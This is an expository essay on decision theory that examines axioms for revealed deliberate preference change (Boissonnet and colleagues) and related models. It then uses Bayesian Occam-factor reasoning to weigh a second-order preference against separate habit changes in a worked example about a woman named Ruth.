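The observer finds out which attributes are relevant by comparing options that differ in a single attribute. A solitary run and a swim differ only in that the swim is pleasant. If she would choose the swim and not the run, pleasantness must be relevant. Boissonnet and colleagues call an attribute "revealed relevant" in a period if, for at least one pair of options that differ only in that attribute, she would choose one and not the other. Let M_t be the set of revealed relevant attributes in period t.

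The strict version of the model assumes that her attribute ordering has no ties. For this version, the 2020 draft gives four conditions:

- **Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP).** Her choices within a period fit a single ranking. For any menu K and smaller menu K′ inside it, if C_t(K) ∩ K′ ≠ ∅, then C_t(K) ∩ K′ = C_t(K′).
- **Justified Indifference.** She is indifferent between two options only if they have the same relevant attributes. If C_t({x, y}) = {x, y}, then (x △ y) ∩ M_t = ∅, where x △ y contains the attributes that only one of the two options has.
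- **Between Consistency.** She makes the same choice whenever the relevant attributes of the options are the same, even in different periods. If x ∩ M_t = x′ ∩ M_t′ and y ∩ M_t = y′ ∩ M_t′, then x ∈ C_t({x, y}) exactly when x′ ∈ C_t′({x′, y′}).
- **Discovery Constrained Cycles.** Once she has moved from M_t to M_t+1 and then on to something else, she never adopts a set she could have reached instead of M_t+1. If M_t′ ≠ M_t+1 for some t′ > t + 1, then M_t △ M_τ ⊈ M_t △ M_t+1 for every τ ≥ t′.

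Between Consistency keeps her tastes for the attributes fixed. Suppose that only pleasantness is relevant in her first year, and she prefers television to a solitary run. In her third year, pleasantness and sociability are both relevant. Television is still pleasant, the run still isn't, and neither is sociable, so she must still prefer television. If her tastes for the attributes could change freely, an observer could explain almost any sequence of choices, and the model would be untestable.

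The reasoning behind the cycle condition is that she must have been aware of every attribute she added or removed (M_t △ M_t+1), so she could have reached any set that differs from M_t only in those attributes. Her choice of M_t+1 shows that she ranks it above the other sets. If she later adopted one of them, she would contradict her own ranking.

According to the theorem in the 2020 draft, a person's choices fit the strict model if and only if they satisfy all four conditions. In that case, the revealed relevant attributes are the only possible ones. To construct a second-order preference from her choices, Boissonnet and colleagues assume that she became aware only of the attributes she changed. They then rank each set she adopted above everything else she could have reached earlier, and the cycle condition prevents contradictions in this ranking. Each new set therefore ranks above all the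 different sets she had before, so every change is an improvement by her own standard.

However, the theorem needs a stronger condition. Suppose the relevant attributes are {p, h} in the first year, {h, s} in the second and {p, s} in the third. She ranks a merely pleasant evening above a merely healthy one in the first year, a healthy one above a sociable one in the second, and a sociable one above a pleasant one in the third. Her choices can satisfy all four conditions because no two years share more than one relevant attribute, so none of these comparisons is repeated. But the three rankings form a cycle, which no transitive attribute ordering can reproduce.

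In the revision of *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022) acknowledge that comparing periods two at a time does not rule out such circles. They rename Between Consistency "Restricted Reversals" and introduce a stronger version, Strong Restricted Reversals, which covers chains of comparisons across any number of periods. Under this version, if she ranks one set of relevant attributes at least as high as a second in one year, and the second at least as high as a third in another year, she can't rank the third strictly above the first in any year.

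The revision also replaces Discovery Constrained Cycles with a simpler condition called Acyclicity. Under Acyclicity, if M_t′ differs from M_t+1 in some later period t′, it must also differ from M_t in at least one attribute that she did not change between t and t + 1. The two conditions rule out the same histories when applied to every period. If her preferences within each period are transitive and the options vary enough, her choices fit the strict model exactly when they satisfy Strong Restricted Reversals, Acyclicity and Justified Indifference.

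In the published article, Boissonnet and colleagues base the model on two principles. The first is that a person must be able to justify a change in her preferences by making attributes relevant or irrelevant, which corresponds to fixed tastes for attributes. The second is that her successive changes must result from consistent deliberation, which corresponds to the absence of cycles.

### Three histories

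The cycle condition is easiest to understand from examples. Suppose that the choices of three people satisfy all the other conditions, and that their relevant attributes over three years are as follows:

| M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₁ △ M₂ | M₁ △ M₃ | Cycle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | {h} | {p, h, s} | {p, h} | {h, s} | Passes |
| {p} | {p, h, s} | {p, h} | {h, s} | {h} | Fails |
| {p} | {p, h} | {p} | {h} | ∅ | Fails |

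The woman who goes from {p} to {h} to {p, h, s} may be consistent, even though she stops caring whether her evenings are pleasant and then starts again. Sociability became relevant when pleasantness returned. If she was unaware of sociability after the first year, she could not have reached {p, h, s} then. Her choices fit the ranking {p, h, s} ▷ {h} ▷ {p}, with the remaining sets lower down. Perhaps she thinks pleasure is too frivolous a reason for choosing an evening unless she also considers her friends.

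The woman who goes from {p} to {p, h, s} to {p, h} has no such defence. She must have been aware of both health and sociability to add them together, so she could have added health alone. Her first change therefore shows that she ranks {p, h, s} above {p, h}. Her second change shows the opposite, since she could have kept the set she had.

A real person might still have a good reason to do this. She might make sociability relevant, spend a year choosing evenings partly for the company, and find that it makes her anxious about being alone. She would then have learned something about what it is like to have that preference. The model cannot represent this kind of learning, because her ranking of preferences is the same before and after she has tried them.

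The person who goes from {p} to {p, h} and back to {p} has relapsed. Adding health shows that he ranks {p, h} above {p}, and dropping it shows the reverse. No single ranking can explain both changes, whatever he was aware of.

The condition is less demanding when people change one attribute at a time, because it then rules out only a return to a set they have already left. Someone could go through all eight possible sets and still pass, for example in the order ∅, {p}, {p, h}, {h}, {h, s}, {p, h, s}, {p, s}, {s}. Even a person whose relevant attributes were drawn afresh at random from the eight sets each year would pass a three-year test about 70 per cent of the time (45 in 64). Someone who fits the model is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to pass over three years as someone whose preferences change at random.

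### A single change and a relapse

With only two periods, the cycle condition rules nothing out, because there is no third period in which a person could adopt a set she had passed over. Any change from M₁ to M₂ fits a second-order preference that ranks M₂ first. Ruth's neighbour has this problem when he compares her habits before and after a single year. Even with complete data for both periods, he could test only whether her tastes for the attributes had stayed fixed and whether the change came from what was relevant to her. He could not tell whether she had a second-order preference, because a fright that made health relevant without one would produce the same data.

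An observer can learn more if he also knows what the person was aware of. Boissonnet and colleagues suggest that researchers could arrange this in an experiment by drawing attention to particular attributes. They cite a study by Chetty and others in which price tags that included tax made the tax salient to shoppers, and one by Dutta and others in which a film informed people in India about an employment scheme.

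Knowing which attributes a person was aware of can change the result of the test. Suppose the woman who passed the test by going from {p} to {h} to {p, h, s} had taken part in an experiment that drew her attention to all three attributes after the first year. She could then have moved straight to {p, h, s} but chose {h}, which implies that she ranked {h} higher. Her later move to {p, h, s} contradicts that ranking, so her choices now fail the test.

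The model's treatment of relapse is a more serious limitation. A smoker may rank {p, h} above {p} all her life, make health relevant to her choices every January, and find by March that only the pleasure of a cigarette matters to her. Such repeated attempts can be good evidence of a second-order preference, but they fail the cycle condition because the model assumes that a person always acquires the highest-ranked preference within her reach and can keep it as long as she likes.

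Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who gives in every day, would pass the test for the wrong reason. His relevant attributes never change, so there is no cycle. If an observer also knew that the addict was fully aware of the danger to his health, the model would imply that the addict prefers to ignore the danger, when he actually wishes it influenced his choices.

A failure therefore counts against a combination of assumptions: that the person has a fixed second-order preference, that she can put it into effect, and that the observer has the right list of attributes. Boissonnet and colleagues interpret a violation of Acyclicity as a sign that her preferences are not changing rationally, and give nudges, conformity and random variation as examples. They also allow that the revealed relevant attributes may not be the ones that matter to her.

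An observer can sometimes explain a relapse by adding to the list of attributes. Suppose the man who went from {p} to {p, h} and back to {p} had a stressful third year, in which he began to care whether an evening was calming (c). His history is then {p}, {p, h}, {p, c}, which passes the test. The observer can check this explanation, because it implies that in the third year the man should no longer be indifferent between a calming evening and an otherwise identical one that isn't calming. But with enough freedom to add attributes, an observer could explain away most failures, so Boissonnet and colleagues advise researchers to settle the list before they look at the choices.

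### Values and convenient ignorance

When a person's choices pass the test, it is still unclear what her second-order preference expresses. In the 2020 draft, Boissonnet and colleagues describe it as purely behavioural, meaning that she chooses as if she had such a ranking. They illustrate this with a consumer who wants to live sustainably and learns how producing meat affects the environment. She might make meat a relevant attribute and eat less of it, so that her behaviour fits her values. Or she might decide to ignore what she has learned because she likes meat.

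Both responses count as deliberate changes in the model, but only one of them resembles a wish to be a better person. The 2022 revision develops the other possibility under the name "motivated preference change". The person makes attributes relevant or irrelevant so that the best option available to her looks as good as possible. Formally, she chooses the reachable set M that maximises

max over x of u(x ∩ M)

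where u is the value of the attributes she takes into account. (The revision allows attributes to have numerical values, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero.)

Suppose Ruth values smoking at +4 for pleasure and −9 for health, as in the earlier salience example, and values abstaining at zero. Her best option is worth 4 if only pleasure is relevant, but 0 if health is relevant too, so she will make health irrelevant as soon as she can. An observer would find a consistent second-order preference in her choices, but it would rank being someone who ignores the danger above being someone who takes it into account.

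People with the same second-order preference can also end up behaving differently. In an example from the 2020 draft, two voters would both most like to judge candidates only on whether they are corrupt. Their second choice would be to judge them on both corruption and being right-wing, their third on being right-wing alone, and their last on neither. Both voters start out judging candidates on neither.

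One voter becomes aware of corruption first and makes it relevant. When she later becomes aware of ideology, she leaves it out because she already has the set of relevant attributes she likes best. The other voter becomes aware of ideology first and makes it relevant. When he later becomes aware of corruption, he adds it, but he can't remove ideology because he is no longer aware that he could reconsider it. Faced with a corrupt right-wing candidate and an honest left-wing one, she chooses the honest candidate and he chooses the corrupt one, although their attribute orderings are also identical.

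If Ruth's brother still smokes after the same medical warning, he may have the same second-order preference as Ruth but have become aware of different attributes, or of the same ones in a different order. The example therefore gives Ruth's neighbour less reason to infer from comparing the two that their second-order preferences differ.

### Indifference and background attributes

Suppose an observer finds that a woman is indifferent between the four pleasant evenings, indifferent between the three unpleasant ones, and prefers every pleasant evening to every unpleasant one. Her choices fit four sets of relevant attributes: {p}, {p, h}, {p, s} and {p, h, s}. Pleasantness may be the only attribute relevant to her, but health could also be relevant if she ranks {p, h} level with {p}, and {h} level with the empty set. The same could be true of sociability.

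Boissonnet and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If ties in the attribute ordering are possible and a person's choices in a period satisfy WARP, any set that includes all the revealed relevant attributes can explain them. The strict model avoids the problem by assuming that irrelevance is the only source of indifference. This assumption is demanding, because a woman who cares about both pleasure and health violates Justified Indifference if she happens to find television exactly as good as a solitary run.

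When ties are possible, an attribute can be relevant without affecting present choices. Boissonnet and colleagues call this a "background attribute", and it matters because it can affect how a person's preferences change. They imagine two employers who are indifferent between Black and other candidates with the same qualifications. One considers race relevant because she knows Black candidates face discrimination, but she thinks race makes no difference to productivity. The other does not consider race at all.

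Both employers then learn that colleges favour minorities in admissions, which in the example makes a degree less informative about a Black candidate. The employer for whom race is a background attribute may stop considering degrees for anyone, to avoid discriminating. The other may start treating race as relevant and discriminate against Black graduates. An observer could not have predicted these different reactions from the employers' earlier choices.

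Background attributes also affect the cycle condition. In the earlier example, the woman's revealed relevant attributes were {p}, then {p, h, s}, then {p, h}. Suppose sociability was already relevant in the first year but made no difference to her choices, because she cares about company only when doing something healthy. Her true history is then {p, s}, {p, h, s}, {p, h}: she first added health and later removed sociability. If she was aware only of health when she made the first change, she could not have reached {p, h} at that point, so her history is no longer contradictory.

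The observer can check part of this explanation against the agent's choices in the second year. She should still be indifferent between television and the pub, since neither is healthy, but not between a solitary run and the running club. If she now prefers the pub to television, her ranking of {p} and {p, s} must have changed, which the model doesn't allow.

The 2020 draft has no simple list of conditions on choices for the version with ties, because several histories may fit the same choices. The observer has to look for an "explanation", which specifies the attributes that changed between every pair of periods. The changes from the first period to the second and from the second to the third must add up to the change from the first to the third. The explanation must also be compatible with a fixed attribute ordering and avoid cycles. The decision maker's choices fit the model if they satisfy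 WARP in every period and at least one such explanation exists.

Ties also make it harder to say what the second-order preference is about. In the first year, {p} and {p, s} would lead this woman to make the same choices. If she ranks one above the other, she has a preference about which considerations to take into account, not only about which options to prefer.

### How much an observer has to see

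The 2020 draft assumes that the observer sees what a person would choose from every possible menu in every period. With three attributes there are 7 options and 2⁷ − 1 = 127 menus. Seven of the menus contain only one option, so they involve no choice, which leaves 120. With a fourth attribute there would be 15 options and 32,767 menus.

The 2022 revision requires only a complete ranking of the options in each period. For seven options, an observer can obtain this from 21 pairwise choices, as long as the person can say when she is indifferent. An experimenter could ask these questions in a few minutes and repeat them a year later. However, most of the choices would be hypothetical, and the experimenter would have to assume that the person's preferences stayed the same while she answered.

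Even this would be much harder for Ruth's neighbour. He has never seen her choose between a running club and dinner with her relatives, so he doesn't know whether she would pick the club. Her actual options may also not separate the attributes. If all her healthy evenings are also less pleasant, he can't tell whether she chooses them for their health benefits or to avoid pleasure. In such cases the 2022 revision treats both attributes as revealed relevant, which is cautious but can make it look as though more attributes changed than did. Overestimating what she changed between two years also means overestimating what she could have reached, so the observer may find a contradiction where there isn't one.

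A more recent model requires less data. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, studies people who, when deliberating, put increasing emphasis on one of two fixed consequences of their choices. Every change in what they choose from the same menu improves that consequence and worsens the other, so they never return to an option they have abandoned. Ertemel's test for cycles works with incomplete observations. But a relapse would fail this test too, and the person in the model need not have a preference about which consequence to emphasise.

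### Choosing a worldview

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) also lets people choose their preferences, but without a separate ranking of them. People adopt "worldviews", which shape how they judge their experiences. They evaluate the future using both their current worldview and the one they expect to have, with weights that depend on a trait called mindset flexibility.

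In a problem from the online appendix, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) have a person with worldview α choose a new worldview α′ to maximise

(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′))

Here z(α′) is what she will do once she has the new worldview, U is the value of doing it under a given worldview, and λ is the weight she gives to her present worldview.

Suppose Ruth now values an evening of television at 5 and a run at 1, but would value them at 0 and 8 if she became health-minded. If she keeps her present worldview, she will watch television, which is worth 5. If she becomes health-minded, she will run, which is worth 8(1 − λ) + λ = 8 − 7λ, where λ is the weight she gives her present worldview. She will therefore change if λ is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If λ is higher, she will stay as she is, even though she knows she would be more satisfied as a runner.

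This Ruth changes because of how much she would value her evenings, judged partly by her current preferences and partly by those she would end up with. She need not care for its own sake what sort of person she is. Boissonnet and colleagues' model can represent someone who does, since the second-order preference can rank sets of attributes in any order. According to the 2022 revision, people in Bernheim and colleagues' model also anticipate how their preferences will change, whereas people in Boissonnet and colleagues' model do not realise that their preferences may change again.

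### Deciding which comparisons to keep

Someone who changes one preference may have to change others to remain consistent. Suppose Ruth prefers wine to a swim and a swim to a run, and then comes to prefer a run to wine. She can't keep both of her old comparisons, because her preferences would go round in a circle. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, propose that a ranking of the comparisons themselves determines which to give up. (AGM is a theory of how to revise beliefs, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson.)

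If Ruth ranks "wine over a swim" above "a swim over a run", she keeps the first preference and ends up with the order run, wine, swim. If she ranks them the other way round, she keeps the second and ends up with swim, run, wine. If she ranks them equally, she gives up both and keeps only her new preference for a run over wine.

Haret and Wallner set out four principles for revising preferences in this way. A person must accept the new preference and build the rest of her ranking only from comparisons she had already made directly. She must keep every old comparison that does not conflict with the new information. The other two require her to choose consistently between old comparisons when she receives further information, although Haret and Wallner show that these apply only when that information doesn't interfere with combinations she could previously have kept. They prove that, under that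 restriction, someone who follows the principles revises her preferences as if she had a fixed ranking of the comparisons.

An observer can therefore infer the ranking from a revision. If Ruth ends up with the order run, wine, swim, she ranks "wine over a swim" above "a swim over a run". This is literally a ranking of first-order preferences, but it may not show which preferences she would like to have. She might keep her preference for wine over a swim because she feels it more strongly, while wishing she could lose it.

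Haret and Wallner themselves compare the new information, which takes priority over the old ranking, to a moral rule or a second-order preference that conflicts with what the person is inclined to want. In Ruth's case, the second-order preference would be whatever led her to put a run above wine. Their model takes that preference as given and explains how the rest of her ranking adjusts to it, so the neighbour can't use it to find out whether she wanted to prefer running before she did.

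The full ranking of comparisons is also difficult to observe. Four ranked options give three comparisons between adjacent options, and so three pairs of comparisons to rank. For each pair, the observer needs to see how the person would revise the same original ranking in response to different information. Once Ruth has revised her preferences, she no longer has the original ranking, so the observer would have to ask her what she would have done in the other two cases.

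## How a simplicity prior weighs one second-order preference against many separate changes

Even if Ruth's choices passed the test of Boissonnet and colleagues, several explanations could still fit them, such as a new concern for her health or four unrelated changes in the same year. Her neighbour therefore needs a way to compare these explanations.

The second-order preference is simpler in one way, because it replaces four causes with one, but it also adds something to Ruth's mind that four separate changes don't require. To weigh these against each other, he has to ask how improbable the four changes would be without a common cause, and how improbable the second-order preference was before he saw them.

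### Bayes' rule and flexible hypotheses

Bayes' rule makes the comparison explicit. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and observed behaviour D,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

The left side gives the posterior odds, or the odds after seeing the behaviour. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of the smoker who quits, the prior odds were even and the likelihood ratio was 2.5, so the posterior odds were 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71 per cent.

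A simplicity prior changes the prior odds. However, MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, argues that simpler hypotheses have an advantage even when the prior odds are equal, because a flexible hypothesis has to spread its probability over more possible observations. His example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One explanation is "add 4 each time". Another is that each number x is followed by

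−x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11

Both rules fit all four numbers. The next number is 15 under the first rule and about −19.9 under the cubic one.

MacKay compares the two general theories behind these rules, "add some whole number" and "apply some cubic formula of this form". If the starting number and the number added can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, the observed sequence has a probability of 1 in 101², or about 0.0001, under the additive theory. The cubic theory has the same choice of starting number plus three fractions, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50, and under it the sequence has a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The observed numbers therefore favour the additive theory by about forty million to one, even though MacKay gave both theories the same prior. He acknowledges that the exact figure depends on the ranges he assumed.

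When a hypothesis has an adjustable quantity, such as the number added, its likelihood is roughly

likelihood with the best-fitting value × Occam factor

The Occam factor is the fraction of a quantity's original range that remains plausible after seeing the data. If the range was 100 wide and the data narrow it to 5, the factor is 1/20. A hypothesis with many adjustable quantities is usually penalised more, but a single quantity with a very wide range can also incur a large penalty. MacKay first sketched this trade-off in his 1991 thesis, and Murray and Ghahramani (2005) computed it for a toy problem in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*.

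### Measuring hypotheses in bits

The same comparison can use message lengths instead of probabilities. In an efficient code, a message with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss takes 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event takes 10. Someone reporting what Ruth did can first state a hypothesis and then describe her behaviour in a code suited to it. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole report shortest.

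This amounts to Bayes' rule with a particular simplicity prior, under which each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis halves its prior probability. Prior odds of 1 to 30 correspond to 4.9 extra bits, and a likelihood ratio of forty million to one saves about 25 bits. A longer hypothesis is worth stating if it shortens the description of the behaviour by more than it adds. (The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language in which one describes it.)

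In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) explain why an observer needs something like a preference for simplicity. In one example, Lisa and Sally check whether a bus runs in six consecutive half-day periods and see the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means the bus ran. Sally picks the simplest theory that fits and expects the pattern to continue. Lisa doesn't care about simplicity and picks the theory that the pattern follows the binary digits of 43/128, which fits equally well but implies that the bus will run in the next period and then never again.

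In their model, an observer predicts a sequence of zeros and ones forever. In the basic version, the sequence follows a fixed rule from a list the observer can consider. If she always uses the simplest rule the sequence has not yet contradicted, she eventually predicts every number correctly, because only finitely many rules are at least as simple as the true one and she discards each wrong one when it fails. An observer who chooses rules by fit alone is right only half the time, because at every point there are rules that fit the past perfectly and disagree about what comes next.

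The result supports simplicity less than it may seem to. It holds for any ranking that puts only finitely many rules ahead of each rule, even if the ranking doesn't match what people ordinarily call simple. Gilboa and Samuelson note that the ranking could equally represent plausibility, aesthetic taste or a Bayesian prior. The advantage also appears only in the long run, and Ruth's neighbour has one year. The theorem gives him a reason to settle on some ranking of explanations before he looks at her behaviour, but no reason to think that one cause is more probable than four.

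Gilboa and Samuelson's second version of the model adds random errors, which makes it more like Ruth's case. A true theory can then fit the record imperfectly, while some other theory will always fit it exactly. "Ex post, one can rationalize anything," they write. They recommend that the observer accept a moderately good fit and prefer theories that have fitted consistently over time. The neighbour should therefore trust an explanation of Ruth's behaviour that he formed in March and that still fits in December more than one he makes up in December. He should also not reject the second-order preference merely because it leaves her diet and her evenings in front of the screen unexplained.

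### How people weigh simple explanations

People's judgments about others' first-order preferences fit Bayes' rule fairly well. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices between bundles of items, such as sweets, by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular item, X. Someone who takes X and three other sweets instead of a single different sweet would probably do so whatever she thought of X, but someone who gives up four other sweets to take X alone probably likes X a lot. A model that inferred preferences from choices using Bayes' rule made predictions that agreed with the participants' rankings.

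By the same reasoning, quitting after a steep price rise is poor evidence of a second-order preference.

Other experiments measured simplicity preferences directly. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, participants saw a cluster of points and two shapes, and had to decide which shape the points had come from. In one task, the shapes were a dot and a line. A line can produce clusters in many more places than a dot can, so when a cluster is equally far from both, the dot is the better guess. Participants tended to favour the simpler shape in such cases. They still did so when asked only which shape was closer, although simplicity was then irrelevant. Artificial neural networks favoured simpler shapes only if trained on the version of the task where this helped.

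The experiments suggest that people's preference for simplicity is partly a habit that persists when it stops being useful. But the experiments used only four pairs of shapes, and the tasks were not about preferences. One reviewer commented that participants were making statistical inferences or perceptual judgments. The results therefore do not show how people weigh one wish to change against four separate changes of taste. They do give the neighbour some reason to write down his assumptions, in case "she wanted to change" appeals to him only because it is simple.

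### The six habits

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that if Ruth's habits change separately, each of the six has a 0.1 probability of improving in a given year. If she has a second-order preference for healthier preferences, each has a 0.4 probability of improving. Under both hypotheses, whether one habit improves does not affect the others. The neighbour's prior odds are 30 to 1 against the second-order preference.

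Each habit that improves is four times as probable under the second-order preference (0.4/0.1). Each habit that doesn't is only two-thirds as probable (0.6/0.9). Four improvements out of six therefore give a likelihood ratio of

4⁴ × (2/3)² ≈ 114

The posterior odds are 114/30, or about 3.8 to 1 in favour of the second-order preference. If only one habit had improved, the likelihood ratio would be 4 × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.53 and the posterior odds about 0.018 to 1.

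| Habits improved | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds for the second-order preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.003 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.018 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.11 to 1 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 4 | 114 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 683 | 23 to 1 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 137 to 1 |

Each further improvement multiplies the odds in favour of the second-order preference by six, because it replaces a factor of 2/3 with a factor of 4. With these numbers, the neighbour should favour separate changes if three habits improve and the second-order preference if four do.

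Describing Ruth's year takes 13.6 bits under separate changes and 6.8 bits under the second-order preference. Adding that preference takes another 4.9 bits, for a total of 11.7. The description with the second-order preference is therefore 1.9 bits shorter, which corresponds to the same odds of 3.8 to 1.

The calculation assumes that the neighbour thought of the wish for healthier preferences before he saw which habits changed. Suppose he decides afterwards that Ruth wished for exactly the changes she made. This fits perfectly, but he could have found a matching wish whatever she had done. If each habit can get better, get worse or stay the same, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns, each with a matching wish. If he treats these wishes as equally probable, his hypothesis gives the observed pattern a probability of 1/729, or 0.0014. If we assume that a wish for healthier preferences would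 stop any habit from getting worse, it gives the pattern a probability of 0.4⁴ × 0.6² = 0.0092, which is nearly seven times as high.

*The exact form of the ‘Ockham factor’* (2019) proves that the logarithm of this kind of averaged likelihood is exactly a measure of fit minus a measure of "flexibility". The made-to-order wish fits perfectly, but its flexibility lowers its log likelihood by 9.5 bits. The paper also cautions against a common shortcut, the penalty in the Bayesian Information Criterion, which depends on the number of adjustable quantities and the amount of data. In one standard type of model the two penalties agree as the data accumulate, but six habits are too few to rely on that agreement.

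### One new concern for health

So far, the neighbour has compared the second-order preference only with four unrelated changes. A single new first-order concern is a better alternative explanation. Perhaps Ruth began to care more about her health after a friend's heart attack, without ever having wished to. This one change could affect several habits at once, as in Dietrich and List's model of salience.

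Suppose that the new concern also gives each habit a 0.4 probability of improving, and that its prior odds relative to separate changes are 1 to 10. The concern then starts out three times as probable as the second-order preference. This might be reasonable because the second-order preference is the longer hypothesis. A second-order preference works by giving Ruth new first-order preferences, so the hypothesis has to include both those preferences and her earlier wish to have them.

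| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Likelihood of Ruth's year | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate changes | 1 | 0.000081 | 6 per cent |
| Second-order preference | 1/30 | 0.0092 | 23 per cent |
| New first-order concern | 1/10 | 0.0092 | 70 per cent |

After four improvements, the new concern is still three times as probable as the second-order preference. Both explanations give the improvements the same likelihood, so this ratio would be the same for any number of habits. If the neighbour watched sixty habits instead of six, he could reject separate changes with near certainty, but he would be no closer to knowing which common cause was at work.

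The neighbour may not need to choose between the new concern and the second-order preference if he only wants to predict what Ruth will do. MacKay points out that an ideal Bayesian prediction averages over all the hypotheses. If the same probabilities apply next year, the neighbour should give Ruth's diet about a 38 per cent chance of improving. Moving probability from the first hypothesis to the second would not change this figure.

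The habits give slight evidence about which cause was at work if one cause is more effective than the other. If the concern left Ruth less to struggle against, and so gave each habit a 0.5 probability of improving, the evidence from her year would favour the concern over the second-order preference by about 5 to 1.

### Evidence that can reverse the result

To favour the second-order preference, the neighbour needs evidence that is more likely under that preference than under a new concern for health. Demanding steps to change what she wants are a good candidate, if they go beyond what is needed to ensure the behaviour.

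Suppose Ruth has kept no wine in the house for eight months and hasn't been tempted to buy any. She then pays for a course that is supposed to remove her remaining taste for it. Ruth probably has a reason for taking the course other than avoiding wine, like the woman who would still want a drug against her craving if she could avoid burgers without effort. A fine for buying wine would be much weaker evidence of such a reason.

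Suppose that someone with the second-order preference has a 0.6 probability of taking such a step, compared with 0.1 for someone with only the new concern. The 0.1 allows for people who are afraid of relapsing or who find the craving unpleasant. The step then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which turns odds of 3 to 1 against the second-order preference into 2 to 1 in favour:

(1/3) × (0.6/0.1) = 2

If the step also has a probability of 0.1 under separate changes, the probabilities become about 65 per cent for the second-order preference, 32 per cent for the new concern and 3 per cent for separate changes.

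The result depends heavily on the 0.1. If three in ten people with only the new concern would pay for the course, perhaps because they are nervous about relapsing, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the new concern remains more probable, by 1.5 to 1. Paying for the course has to be more than three times as probable under the second-order preference to outweigh the prior.

The absence of such steps is also evidence, though weaker. If Ruth didn't take a course, and the neighbour is sure he would have known if she had, the odds against the second-order preference rise from 3:1 to 6.75:1. But he sees her mainly through a window, so he probably wouldn't have known. An old diary entry in which Ruth wished she cared more about her health could have the same effect as her taking the course, because such an entry would be much less likely if her concern had arisen without an earlier wish.

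### What happens with other numbers

Because the inputs are invented, the table changes one input at a time to show which ones affect the comparison between the second-order preference and separate changes after Ruth's year.

| Changed assumption | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds for the second-order preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Separate habits improve with probability 0.2 | 9 | 0.3 to 1 |
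| The second-order preference raises the probability only to 0.2 | 13 | 0.42 to 1 |
| The second-order preference raises it to 0.9 | 81 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Smoking and drinking always change together | 28 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Prior odds are 1 to 10 | 114 | 11 to 1 |
| Prior odds are 1 to 100 | 114 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Prior odds are 1 to 1,000 | 114 | 0.11 to 1 |

Doubling the probability that habits improve on their own, from 0.1 to 0.2, is enough to favour separate changes. The neighbour could estimate this probability better by seeing how often habits improve among people like Ruth, although some of those people will have second-order preferences themselves.

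A more powerful second-order preference isn't always a better explanation. If it gave each habit a 0.9 probability of improving, the four improvements would be less surprising, but it would be hard to explain why Ruth still eats badly and spends her evenings in front of a screen. The fit is best when the probability is 2/3, the proportion of habits that improved, and the posterior odds would then be about 9 to 1.

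The weakest assumption is probably that habits change independently. If Ruth always smoked when she drank, giving up one would have helped her give up the other, so the neighbour should count three changes out of five instead of four out of six, which makes the odds almost even. If going to bed late was also part of that routine, he should count two changes out of four, and the odds fall to 0.24 to 1. The closed bar from the earlier example could therefore explain much of the change in her behaviour that year without any change in what she wanted.

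The prior odds are the hardest to justify. MacKay says that they can reflect either a taste for simple theories or past experience, which might lead to different odds here. An observer who values simplicity may be reluctant to posit a preference about preferences. But wishes to change seem to be common, judging by the surveys of smokers. Those surveys are only a rough guide, because they covered quitting and not cravings, and few people who want to quit go on to change three other habits. Still, the neighbour shouldn't assign very long odds against a second-order preference merely because it adds an item to the theory.

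People often develop new concerns for their health too, so experience would raise the prior odds of both common causes. If the neighbour thought the two were equally frequent, he would be undecided between them both before and after watching Ruth's habits. None of the changes in the table that concern separate habits would affect this comparison.

Another objection is that a second-order preference can vary in strength. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to calculating, say, a 60 per cent probability that a coefficient in a model is exactly zero. He would rather keep the term and shrink it towards zero. In Ruth's case, the neighbour would estimate how strong her wish is. Suppose he initially gives a probability of 80 per cent to no wish, 17 per cent to a weak one that gives each habit a 0.2 chance of improving, and 3 per cent to a strong one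 that gives each a 0.4 chance. Leaving aside other common causes, her four improvements would change these probabilities to about 13, 34 and 54 per cent. The neighbour would then have good evidence that Ruth has some wish, but much less that it is strong.

### Counting rules of preference change

In the six-habit calculation, a second-order preference makes improvements more probable. A second-order preference can also simplify the description of how a person's preferences change from one occasion to the next. In the model of Boissonnet and colleagues, a person can change the relevance only of attributes she has become aware of. With two attributes, pleasure (p) and health (h), we can count exactly how much a second-order preference simplifies that description.

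A rule of preference change specifies which set of relevant attributes a person will adopt next, given the set she has now and the attributes she becomes aware of. Suppose that only pleasure is relevant to her now:

| She becomes aware of | Sets she can adopt | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {p} | 1 |
| Pleasure | ∅, {p} | 2 |
| Health | {p}, {p, h} | 2 |
| Both | ∅, {p}, {h}, {p, h} | 4 |

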